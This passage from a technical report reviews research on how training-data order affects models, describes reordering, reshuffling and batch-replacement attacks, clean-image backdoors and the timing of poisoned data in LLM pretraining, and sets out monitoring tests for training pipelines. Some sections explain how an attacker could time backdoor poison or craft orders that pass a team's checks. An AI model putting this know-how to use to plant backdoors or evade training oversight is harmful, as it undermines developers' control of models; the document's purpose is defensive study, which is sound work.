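Training runs usually raise the learning rate at the start and lower it towards the end. This makes even the first-order term depend on order, because a batch that arrives at a high learning rate moves the weights further. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so wears away what earlier batches contributed. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, combine the two effects in one coefficient for the update at step i:

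cᵢ = ηᵢλ × ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ (1 − ηⱼλ)

λ is the weight decay strength. The first factor is small if the learning rate was low at step i, and the product is small if a lot of decay came afterwards.

To measure what a model retains, the researchers computed the loss of finished models on each training batch and plotted it in the order the batches had arrived. They drew about 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The loss on early batches was close to the loss on text the models had never seen. It was lowest on later batches, but often not on the very last ones, because the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then.

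Large changes to Adam's momentum settings, including switching momentum off, barely altered the shape of the curves. The learning-rate schedule and weight decay affected it much more. Optimizer memory may therefore matter a lot in short comparisons but have little effect on what a model retains after a long run.

The curves also predicted where in training the data would help the model most. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, each time putting the same 5 billion tokens of a code-heavy mix into a different tenth of the run. Under all three learning-rate schedules, the model did best on held-out data from that mix when the tokens were placed where the curve was lowest. For the schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place was before the cut.

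They use the same reasoning to explain a result from Meta's Llama 3. Ending training on GSM8K's training questions greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on that benchmark but didn't help the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell to zero.

An attacker who can delay chosen samples would therefore do better to place them shortly before the end of training than at the very end. This uneven retention might also help an auditor work out when a model was trained on particular data.

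### Language models trained in a chosen order

Most evidence on how data order affects language models comes from curriculum learning, in which researchers sort the training data, usually from easy to hard, to try to improve the model.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They trained every model of a given size on the same sequences of 2,048 tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three measures: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are.

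On average across the models of up to 410 million parameters, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by learning age had no consistent effect on the grammar tests. An order can therefore damage one narrow ability without obviously affecting others, and an overall benchmark score might not reveal the damage.

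The effects were strongest in the smallest models. At 410 million parameters, the gain from verb variety had disappeared and the differences in training stability had mostly narrowed. With shorter training, of 10 to 60 billion tokens, most of the orders gave similar results even in small models. Reversing the verb order removed much of its benefit, which suggests that the direction of the sort matters.

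Elgaar and Amiri caution that sorting the data also changed when the models saw each kind of source. The word-frequency order, for instance, put more computer code early and more web text late. They used three random seeds only for the two smallest model sizes, so chance may explain some of the differences in the larger models.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that models trained with a curriculum matched the random baseline's performance in 18–45% fewer steps. The larger savings came from experiments that drew easy and hard texts from a big pool, so those models didn't necessarily train on the same data as the baseline.

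The study's cleanest test of order used a fixed set of 10 billion tokens and a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Five of six sorted orders beat the random one for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but most of the advantage had gone by the end. Sorting by diversity of vocabulary still gave a best score 1.8% above the baseline's. In another experiment, models that started with sorted data and then switched to random data kept an improvement of up to 3.5%, so later shuffling doesn't always erase the effect of an early order. All these runs used a constant learning rate, and the results could differ under a schedule that gives late data less influence.

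### Chance and choice

Any two random shuffles produce slightly different models, so a deliberate order has to be compared with that ordinary variation. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffle seeds for each, and compared the losses on held-out text. The last column below applies Sweeney's formula for the number of seeds that would give an 80% chance of detecting the average gap:

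| Learning rate | Average gap in loss between mixtures | Standard deviation from order | Comparisons of single seeds that changed sign | Seeds needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

Quadrupling the learning rate increased the variation caused by data order almost fourfold, roughly as the theory of optimizer memory predicts. At the highest rate, a team that tried one seed per mixture would have picked the mixture that was better on average only slightly more than half the time. However, all the differences are a few thousandths of a unit of loss, too small for anyone to notice in use.

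They would still be enough to rig a close comparison. The best of 25 random draws typically lies about two standard deviations from the average. Someone who tried 25 seeds at the highest rate and reported only the best could lower the reported loss by about 0.008, over six times the real gap between the mixtures.

Deliberate ordering can change the model more than random shuffling because its effects can add up. Sweeney calculates that in a run of N independently shuffled stretches, the order effects partly cancel and their total grows with √N. If somebody biases every stretch in the same direction, the total can grow with N. Over 100 stretches, that would be 100 times the effect of one stretch instead of 10 times. Sweeney assumes that the approximation holds throughout and that later training tends to shrink earlier differences, and did not test the calculation on a full pretraining run.

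Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, searched directly for good orders. They trained a 636-million-parameter model once on Wikipedia text and saved its weights after every batch. For each saved version and each batch, they then computed the update that Adam would make and how that update would change if the weights were slightly different. These results let them estimate the weights that any other order would produce without retraining, so an automatic search could compare many orders.

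With 256 batches, the best order the researchers found gave a perplexity of 1.318, against 1.370 for a random order. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) But perplexity also varied a lot between random orders. When the researchers guessed the perplexity of ten random orders by picking numbers between the lowest and highest of the ten, they were off by 0.047 on average. The ten results must therefore have spanned at least 0.047, nearly as much as the 0.052 difference between the best order and the random one.

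An attacker could use the same method to search for a harmful order, but the search would be impractical for a large run because the number of combinations of saved weights and batches grows with the square of the number of steps. For the example run, the search would require computing 100 million batch gradients, 10,000 times as many as the training.

### Conditions that change the effect

Large, well-mixed batches should weaken the effect of order, because swapping two batches changes little if every batch closely resembles the whole dataset. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical random difference between a batch's gradient and the average. But teams often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which offsets some of the benefit. Large batches also help less if the mixing is poor. The affine formula that drew each batch of 1,000 sequences from only four shards would produce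 batches that differ from one another much more than random ones do, and an attacker who can choose which samples go together can make them differ even more.

A lower learning rate reduces the effect too, but with Adam the effect may shrink only in proportion to the learning rate. Reshuffling before each epoch helps in runs with several epochs, because a harmful order in one epoch is unlikely to recur in the next. A single-epoch run is shuffled only once, though the effects of order in different parts of the run can still partly cancel.

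Fine-tuning on a small dataset is probably more exposed. A set of 10,000 samples in batches of 50 gives only 200 steps per epoch, so chance differences average out less, and no long training run follows to gradually undo the result. Late pretraining is exposed for a similar reason, as long as the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from the data. Marin's cooldown, for example, lasted 32,000 steps, which would give an attacker much more opportunity than the three steps at the end of Llama 3's training.

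## Attacks that reorder, reshuffle or reselect genuine data

An attacker can't find a harmful order by trial and error, because every trial would mean training the model again. Shumailov and colleagues avoid the retraining by sorting the data by loss. Their 2021 experiments are still the main evidence on attacks that leave every sample intact.

### Watching one epoch, then sorting

The attacker's code sits between the stored data and the training loop. If it has no access to the model, it works in four steps:

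1. During the first epoch, it passes every batch to the model unchanged and keeps a copy. It also trains a surrogate model on each batch.
2. Before the next epoch, it computes the surrogate's loss on everything it has recorded and sorts the recordings by loss.
3. When the training loop requests a batch, the code reads the scheduled one as usual, throws it away and delivers the next one from the sorted list.
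4. It trains the surrogate on the delivered batches too, so that the surrogate's losses stay close to the target's, and sorts again for the following epoch.

On CIFAR-10, the attack did about as much damage when it sorted data by a surrogate model's losses as when it used the target's own, even though the surrogate, LeNet-5, is a much weaker network than the ResNet-18 under attack.

*Batch reordering* changes the order of batches but keeps each batch's contents the same. *Batch reshuffling* moves samples between batches but still uses each sample once per epoch. Unlike the other two, *batch replacement* repeats some samples and leaves others out.

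Shumailov and colleagues tried four ways of sorting. If eight batches have ranks from 1 (lowest loss) to 8 (highest), the model receives them in these orders:

| Policy | Order of delivery |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| High to low | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inwards | 8, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 |
| Oscillating outwards | 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 2, 8, 1 |

For reshuffling, the code sorts individual samples and then cuts the list into batches. With batches of 32 and the low-to-high policy, the first batch contains the 32 samples with the lowest loss on the surrogate model, and the last contains the 32 with the highest. Reordering can't produce batches this lopsided, because each reordered batch is still a random draw.

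The paper's theory also predicts that reshuffling should do more harm. For a simplified model with one weight and normally distributed gradients, Shumailov and colleagues show that sorting is sure to raise the expected size of the order-dependent part of the weight update if

σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

where μ is the average gradient, σ is how much gradients vary between the items being sorted, and m and M are the lowest and highest curvature. Averaging 32 samples into a batch leaves μ the same but makes σ about 5.7 times smaller. An attacker who can only move whole batches therefore has much less variation to exploit.

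The researchers found the same weakness in a two-parameter model fitted to points scattered around the line y = 2x + 17. Training on one randomly chosen point at a time recovered the line. When they sorted the points by error, the parameters kept swinging around the right values, and a learning rate ten times higher made the swings much larger. When they used batches of four and reordered only the batches, the swings shrank enough for training to settle on the line.

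### Results on pictures and news articles

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and on AGNews, a set of news articles that a model has to sort into topics. They trained for 100, 200 and 50 epochs respectively, and the attack ran in every epoch after the first. The table shows test accuracy in per cent with batches of 32, as a range over the four policies:

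| Dataset | No attack | Reordering | Reshuffling | Reordering, fresh batches | Reshuffling, fresh batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 | 89.4–90.3 | 10.6–35.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 72.4–74.9 | 56.6–62.4 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 | 90.1–91.0 | 49.7–88.5 |

In the experiments without fresh batches, the attacker reused the batches recorded in the first epoch throughout the run. Reordering these batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 points on CIFAR-100, but had almost no effect on AGNews.

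Reshuffling did more damage than the table shows. According to the paper, the image models performed close to random guessing in almost every epoch after the first. The table's figures are higher because the researchers reported each run's best model, which they say came from the first epoch, before the attack started. That explanation doesn't fit every row, because the reshuffled CIFAR-100 models had training accuracies above 96%, which they could hardly have reached in one epoch.

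Reordering did less damage in the runs reported in the paper's appendix, where the attacker drew new batches for each epoch before sorting them. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. The researchers ran each configuration only once and put the standard deviation between runs at 1 to 3 points for the image models, so some of these losses may be due to chance.

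In normal training, the fresh batches also had fresh augmentation, which for the CIFAR images was a random crop and rotation. An attacker who replays recorded batches shows the model identical crops in every epoch, which would encourage it to memorise them whatever order they arrive in. The reordered CIFAR-10 models scored over 99% on the training data, compared with 95.5% for the normal model. The paper has no control run that delivers the recorded batches in random order, so most of the 12-point loss may come from repeating the same crops and batches. The AGNews results also suggest this, since text has no crops to repeat and reordering had no effect there.

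Reshuffling remained harmful with fresh batches, so repeated crops can't explain all of its effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was no higher than 36% under any policy. On AGNews, three of the four policies cut accuracy to between 50% and 62%, while oscillating inwards lowered it by about two points. The AGNews results are less certain because their standard deviation between runs was as high as 15 points.

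The training settings may have made the CIFAR-10 model unusually fragile. The researchers used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times its usual default, and the order of the data has a larger effect at higher learning rates. They also tried rates of 0.01 and 0.001, and concluded that the attacks work well if the learning rate is high enough and the surrogate is still learning.

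### Damage from a single epoch

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch and shuffled the data normally in all the others. They call this an "availability" attack because it aims to slow training down. The most harmful order, in which each batch contained a single class, undid much of the model's progress, and accuracy had still not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

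Reordering whole batches from low to high in that one epoch left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. Repeated crops are an unlikely cause, since the model saw them in only one epoch. But the gap is no larger than the variation the researchers report between runs, and this was a single comparison.

### A backdoor built from clean images

Batch replacement can lower accuracy, and Shumailov and colleagues also used it to plant a backdoor without showing the model any altered images or wrong labels.

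The method works because training uses only the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have similar averages. Suppose a poisoned batch would change two weights in proportion to (3, −1). Two clean images with gradients (5, 0) and (1, −2) have the same average, so training on them has the same effect. The attacker computes the gradient of a batch that contains the trigger, then searches the dataset for clean images that together produce nearly the same gradient. Rance and colleagues' AugMix attack later adapted this idea, adjusting blending settings to match the gradient instead.

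For each rigged batch, the researchers drew 300 random candidates and kept the best match. Up to 30% of each rigged batch consisted of ordinary images, so that the model kept learning its normal task.

The target was VGG16, an image classifier, which the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs before delivering the rigged batches. The paper gives the number of these batches as 10, 80 or 90 in different places, but notes that three to five were enough for most models. They tested two triggers, a flag-like pattern over the whole image and a set of nine white lines across the top. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present, with the standard deviation across target classes:

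| Training data and attacker's access | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary poisoning with altered images and labels | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Clean images, flag trigger, access to the model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Clean images, flag trigger, surrogate only | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
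| Clean images, white lines, access to the model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| Clean images, white lines, surrogate only | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

With the flag trigger, batches of 32 and access to the model, the attack was nearly as effective as ordinary poisoning. It was also harder to notice, because the model's accuracy on normal images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% without an attack and 73.3% with ordinary poisoning. The white-lines trigger was far less effective, and without access to the model it barely beat chance.

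Both triggers are conspicuous, since each affects about 30% of the image. Even without an attack, they raised the model's error rate from about 20% to 31%. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the attacker mainly controls which answer the model gives when it makes a mistake on an unfamiliar image. The small, inconspicuous triggers common in ordinary poisoning might be harder to plant this way.

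The same method can change the model's answer for one chosen image. Three to five rigged batches were enough for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, about ten for MobileNet and about 50 for VGG16. The models lost at most 10% of their accuracy on other images.

The researchers also planted a backdoor in a small text classifier, with 50 commas as the trigger. With batches of 32, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 69% of the time when the attacker had access to it and 58% when the attacker used a surrogate model instead, compared with 16% after normal training. With batches of 128, the first two rates were 5% and 3%.

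### From small classifiers to large training runs

In the sorting attacks, the attacker spends the first epoch only observing the data, so a run with a single epoch would end before the sorting could start. Malicious prefetching code in the example run could rearrange the 20 batches waiting in the loader's buffer, which is 20,000 sequences at a time out of 10 million. Each group would still be a random sample of the whole dataset, so the model would never go long without seeing any particular kind of text.

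If the dataset is public, the attacker can score it before the run starts. Scoring a sequence takes about a third of the computation that training on it does, so a surrogate 100 times smaller than the target could score the whole dataset with about 0.3% of the run's computation. But the attacker would need control of the sampling software to deliver the whole dataset in order of score. The scores would also become outdated as the target learned, whereas the 2021 attack sorted the data again before every epoch.

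Larger batches weaken the effect of order, and the 2021 experiments used only 32 to 128 samples per batch. The example run uses 1,000, so its gradients vary about 5.6 times less from batch to batch than they would with 32.

Large batches also make it harder to imitate a poisoned gradient by drawing candidates at random. Shumailov and colleagues derive a formula for the number of draws needed to match one component of a target gradient. If the target lies one standard deviation from the average with batches of 32, it lies 5.6 standard deviations away with batches of 1,000, and matching it takes over 600,000 times as many draws by their formula. An attacker who selected samples one by one could do much better. The researchers also point out that a bigger dataset offers more gradients to choose from. Even the simple search with 300 candidates would take as much gradient computation for each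 rigged batch as 300 normal steps, or 3% of the example run, unless the attacker used a smaller surrogate.

Large batches offer less protection against reshuffling, because the attacker decides what goes into them. On CIFAR-100 with fresh batches, accuracy under reshuffling was around 60% with batches of 32 and between 13% and 17% with batches of 128.

Still, language models may resist reshuffling better than image classifiers do. A batch of pictures with similar losses may contain mostly one class, and the model can do well by giving the same answer to everything. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a language model has to predict thousands of different tokens, so even a very uniform batch teaches it a variety of things. ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales each signal according to its average over the batch, and lopsided batches would distort those averages. Most language models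 normalise each token separately. The 2021 paper didn't test either explanation.

The closest available evidence comes from Elgaar and Amiri's curriculum experiments, in which sorting the data filled each batch with similar text, much as a reshuffling attack does. The models didn't collapse, but Elgaar and Amiri didn't sort by loss or choose the orders to do harm.

A brief search found no independent replication of the 2021 results and no test of an order-only attack on a large language model. It found one later ordering attack, on a small image classifier.

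### A harmful start to training

*Let the Neurons Die*, a paper from researchers at the University of Toronto, describes an attack on networks that use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every sample receives no gradient and stops learning, or "dies". The attacker tries to kill units by choosing which samples the model is trained on first.

The attack builds this opening sequence one sample at a time. It tries every unused image in a pool of 5,000 as the next sample, starting from the same saved weights each time, and keeps the one that leaves the lowest total weight in a chosen layer. Lower weights make negative inputs more likely. The rest of the dataset then follows, with every image and label unchanged.

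The researchers tested the attack on MNIST's 60,000 training images with a simple network. Normal training reached 95.93% accuracy after five epochs. With 20, 50, 75 and 100 images in the chosen order at the start, accuracy was 95.39%, 95.67%, 95.27% and 95.04%, so it didn't always fall as the sequence got longer. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

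The attacker needed full access to the model and a lot of computation. The published procedure for choosing 100 images, if followed literally, takes about 25 million single-image updates, while the five-epoch run itself uses 300,000 images, counting repeats.

The same paper shows how much more an attacker could do by adding data. The researchers made 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, and mixed them into the training set. For most digits, accuracy after five epochs was 86–88%, even though the training software shuffled the data. In one method of making these images, the researchers ran the ordering attack on a separate copy of the network, then searched for images that would reproduce the damaged copy's gradients. An attacker may therefore benefit from a harmful order without controlling the order of the victim's data.

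### Choosing when poisoned data arrives

Controlling the order could also help an attacker who has already planted bad data. For example, someone might get poisoned web pages into a public dataset, and an accomplice with access to the data loader could decide when the model trains on them. If the pages were in the dataset when the team recorded its hashes, every sample would still match its hash and arrive exactly once.

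Studies of poisoned pretraining data usually assume that the attacker cannot control the order of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, placed poisoned documents at random positions among 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained further to become chatbots.

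For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents placed at random, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Since random placement already works with so few documents, better timing could add little.

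The researchers then tested timing directly on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. They restarted its pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through and varied both the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Success depended mostly on the total number of poisoned samples the model had seen. When each poisoned batch contained more of them, the model needed more in total, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several updates.

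An attacker should therefore spread poisoned samples thinly, but random shuffling already does this almost perfectly. If 250 poisoned sequences fall at random among the 10,000 batches of the example run, only about three pairs will share a batch. An attacker who controlled the schedule could separate those pairs, but doing so would make little difference.

The stage of pretraining made little difference to how quickly the model learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues resumed training the Pythia model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step run, using up to ten batches of only poisoned samples. When all three checkpoints used the same learning rate, four batches were enough for the attack to work well on each. When each checkpoint kept its original learning rate, the attack took roughly as many batches, although the results from step 35,000 were noisier.

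Timing matters more for how long a backdoor lasts. When the researchers continued training on clean data, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell, so an attacker would want to insert the poison late. But just after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which could reveal the backdoor. Clean training quickly reduced these false alarms and removed the backdoor more slowly. An attacker who controls the schedule could therefore place the poison late enough for the backdoor to survive but early enough for the false alarms to fade.

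The differences were clearer in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and placed the poisoned samples at the start, at the end or throughout the data. Spreading them out worked best. At a constant learning rate, putting them at the end also worked well with 100 or more poisoned samples, but not with 20. When the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, poisoning at the end mostly failed because the last updates were so small. This agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that the very end of training is often a poor place for data that a model should retain.

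The paper is inconsistent about poisoning at the start, since the text says that 20 samples were enough while the captions describe this placement as mostly ineffective. In a longer test, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Spreading the poison out worked best overall, so an attacker who controlled the order of the data in this fine-tuning run would have gained little over an ordinary shuffle.

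Later training can also undo the effect of carefully timing poisoned data during pretraining. After Souly and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model, rewarding English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor meant to bypass safety training didn't survive later fine-tuning, but one that produced gibberish did, even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

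Batch replacement may be the more useful addition to ordinary poisoning, because it can increase how often the model trains on the poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker has planted only 100 documents, which was too few in the experiments with random placement. A malicious data loader could deliver each of them three times and drop 200 harmless sequences to make room. Souly and colleagues' results don't show whether 100 documents delivered three times each work as well as 300 different ones.

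## Monitoring batches and training signals during a run

Counting how often each document arrives would expose a malicious loader that delivers planted documents several times each. Other manipulations keep the counts correct but change which samples share a batch or the order in which batches arrive. A training team can test for all of these during the run without secret keys, as long as it has a reliable log of what the ranks received.

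The ranks themselves should log the number of each sequence they receive, because a compromised loader could deliver one sequence and report another's number. A rank can find the number of a tokenized, fixed-length sequence by looking up its hash in the team's list. For packed or augmented samples, the team has to trust the preprocessing workers' numbers or repeat their work.

### Counting samples

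The most exact test is to keep one bit for each sequence and set it when the sequence arrives. The bits take up 1.25 megabytes for the example run's 10 million sequences, and would take up about 200 megabytes for the roughly 1.6 billion sequences in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. If a bit is already set when its sequence arrives, the loader has repeated that sequence. Any bit still unset at the end of the run marks a sequence that never arrived. If the run repeats some sources on purpose, or the dataset contains identical sequences that share a hash, the team needs a small counter for each sequence instead of a bit.

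A monitor can detect a repeated sequence as soon as it appears, but can confirm an omission only at the end of the run. Batch replacement puts repeated samples in the place of omitted ones, so the first repeat is enough of a warning. If the loader drew every sequence at random from the whole dataset instead of working through a shuffled list, the first repeat would come after about 4,000 sequences on average, or four batches. By the end, the run would have missed 3.7 million sequences.

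### The mix of sources in a batch

Reshuffling moves samples between batches and leaves every count correct, so the team has to look at what each batch contains. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the example dataset. A batch of 1,000 sequences should then hold 100 mathematics sequences on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

A batch with 140 is 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of 140 or more is about 1 in 27,500. A bell curve gives about 1 in 80,000, but it is less accurate for such counts because its upper tail is too short. Over 10,000 batches, chance alone would produce 0.36 such batches on average, and about 30% of runs without tampering would contain at least one. One batch of 140 is therefore a reason to check the log but weak evidence of tampering. Three in the same run would be much stronger evidence,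 since fewer than 1% of runs without tampering would have that many.

False alarms increase with the number of sources. A team that watches 20 sources makes 200,000 comparisons over the run, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off by chance more than 500 times. Raising the threshold to 5.5 standard deviations would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the mathematics count would then have to reach 153 to trigger the alarm.

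Running totals reveal a small, persistent bias better than counts from single batches do. The example dataset has a million mathematics sequences, so the first half of the run should include about 500,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 474. If an attacker raised the average from 100 per batch to 101, nobody could see the change in a single batch, but by the halfway point the total would be 5,000 too high, which is more than ten standard deviations.

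The test also has to match the loader's rules. If the loader takes a fixed number of sequences from each source, as Levanter does, a count of 101 where 100 is expected is an error. Counting sequences by source would have missed Marin's shuffle fault, which occurred within each source, but counting them by shard might have caught it.

### Drift and correlation along the run

Reordering whole batches changes neither the counts nor the mix. The team can check for it by scoring every batch with a reference model, a small language model whose weights stay fixed. In a well-shuffled run, the batches' average losses under this model scatter around the same level from start to finish. The loss of the model in training is less useful because it falls as the model learns. Like running an attacker's small surrogate, the scoring would take well under 1% of the run's computation.

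The team can then test for drift, by comparing early batches with late ones, and for correlation between neighbours:

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where xₜ is the reference loss of batch t and x̄ is the average over all batches. For 10,000 batches in random order, r should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Sorting batches by loss in either direction pushes r close to 1. The two oscillating orders that Shumailov and colleagues tried, which alternate between high and low losses, push it close to −1.

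Even a weaker attack should stand out. If malicious prefetching code could sort only the 20 batches in its buffer, r would be about 0.7, assuming the reference model and the attacker's surrogate give the same losses. If their losses had a correlation of only 0.5, r would fall to about 0.18, which is still 18 standard deviations from zero.

Reference losses can expose reshuffling too. The average loss of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences varies about 32 times less than the loss of a single sequence. If an attacker sorts the sequences by loss before cutting them into batches, the batch averages vary almost as much as single sequences do. The table shows where each manipulation should leave traces:

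| Manipulation | Sample counts | Mix within batches | Sequence of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch replacement | Repeats and omissions | Changes if the attacker favours unusual samples | May change |
| Batch reshuffling | Correct | Batches differ too much from one another | Often changes too |
| Batch reordering | Correct | Normal | Drift or correlation |

Teams that change the data mixture, for example before a cooldown, have to run these tests separately for each phase, or the planned change will look like drift.

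### Orders that pass every test

An attacker who knows what the team measures can keep those measurements normal. Suppose two mathematics sequences from the same shard have nearly the same reference loss, but only one is full of rare words. If the attacker swaps them between an early batch and a late one, the sample counts, source totals and average loss don't change noticeably. With millions of such swaps, the attacker could push rare words towards the end of the run. Ordering data by word frequency can matter, since Elgaar and Amiri's small models lost accuracy on a few kinds of phrase when trained that way.

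The team could add a test for rare words, but the attacker could switch to sentence length or to the opinions a text expresses. It would help to choose some tests only after the run and apply them to the log, because the attacker couldn't have balanced the batches against those tests.

No statistical test can reliably catch someone who tries 25 seeds and keeps the one that suits them best, because the chosen order is still a random shuffle and passes about as often as any other. To rule out both kinds of attack, the team has to commit to a seed and schedule in advance and check that deliveries match the schedule exactly.

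### Throughput and loss in the SmolLM3 run

Training software already logs several numbers that can indirectly reveal a data fault. These include the loss, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient, which shows how strongly a batch influences the weight update), their variation from step to step, and throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. Hugging Face describes in its training playbook how two of these signals exposed faults in the data pipeline of SmolLM3, which it trained on 384 GPUs for nearly a month.

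Within hours of the launch, throughput fell steeply, with repeated sharp drops. The drops hadn't occurred in the team's short test runs, and the engineers suspected hardware. Monitoring showed that the big fall coincided with slow reads from storage. The 24-terabyte dataset was on a shared system that keeps frequently used files in its own storage and moves the rest to S3 when space runs out. The dataset and other teams' files had brought the system to its capacity limit, so it was moving shards to S3 during training, and the run stalled while it fetched them back.

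The team copied the dataset to each machine's local drives. A machine brought in to replace a failed one would have no data, and copying it over took at least an hour and a half, so the engineers kept a spare machine with the dataset already loaded.

The individual drops continued and became sharper. The engineers could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. When they cut the planned number of steps from 3.2 million to 32,000, the drops got smaller. They then examined the loader, which they had never used for a large run. It was building one giant index that grew with every training step and used more and more shared memory. They replaced it with the loader from SmolLM2, the previous model, and throughput recovered.

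But the loss was now noisier. The replacement loader read sequences one after another from each document, so a single long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch and cause a spike. Having the loader read in random order risked using too much memory, so the team shuffled the tokenized sequences on the local drives instead, with a different seed for each epoch. The shuffle took about an hour, and the loss curve was smooth after the relaunch.

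The noisy loader's fault affected which sequences shared a batch, so checking hashes would not have revealed it, and checking counts probably wouldn't have either. The engineers noticed it because they had a smoother curve from the old loader to compare with and had seen a similar shuffling bug years earlier. A team without that experience might have accepted the noise as normal.

Neither signal revealed the run's most expensive fault, the shared random seed that forced the team to restart after a trillion tokens. The loss kept falling and the logs looked normal. The team found the fault because SmolLM3 scored lower on benchmarks than the smaller SmolLM2 had at the same point in training.

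A drop in throughput could also reveal an attacker who runs a surrogate model on the training machines, or who reads scheduled batches and discards them. But a loader that requests the same sequences in a different order does hardly any extra work, and prefetching can hide small delays.

### Batch heterogeneity

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with long documents and proposes a way to measure it. Arcee, an AI company, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens. Standard packing software splits a document that is too long for one sequence and puts the pieces next to each other in the batch, so a few very long documents can dominate it. Shuffling the documents beforehand doesn't help, because each document's pieces stay together.

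Arcee's measure, batch heterogeneity, compares the worst part of a batch with the average:

BatchHetₜ = maxᵢ Lᵢ − (1/M) Σᵢ Lᵢ

The software divides the batch at step t into M microbatches, and Lᵢ is the loss on microbatch i. If the microbatch losses average 2.0 and the highest is 2.6, the batch heterogeneity is 0.6.

For roughly the last 15% of the run, Arcee used a new loader that keeps thousands of documents open at once. To fill a sequence, it picks an open document at random, reads on from where it last stopped, and picks another if there is still room. After the switch, batch heterogeneity fell by a factor of 4.23, and the step-to-step variance of the loss by a factor of 2.4. Arcee changed the data mixture at the same point, so the loader may not account for all of the improvement. In a small internal experiment, the new loader reduced batch heterogeneity by 46%. With the old packing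 method, batches had to be seven times larger to reach the same level of heterogeneity.

Monitoring batch heterogeneity takes almost no extra computation, since the software computes the losses anyway. But it would be a poor way to detect an attack that sorts samples by loss. Each batch would contain samples of similar difficulty, so its heterogeneity would fall, while the average loss would swing from one step to the next. A team would have to investigate unusually low heterogeneity as well as high, and track how much the average loss varies between steps. Reordering whole batches would change each batch's heterogeneity only slightly, because the model would have learned more or less by the time it reached that batch.

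### Hardware faults that resemble data faults

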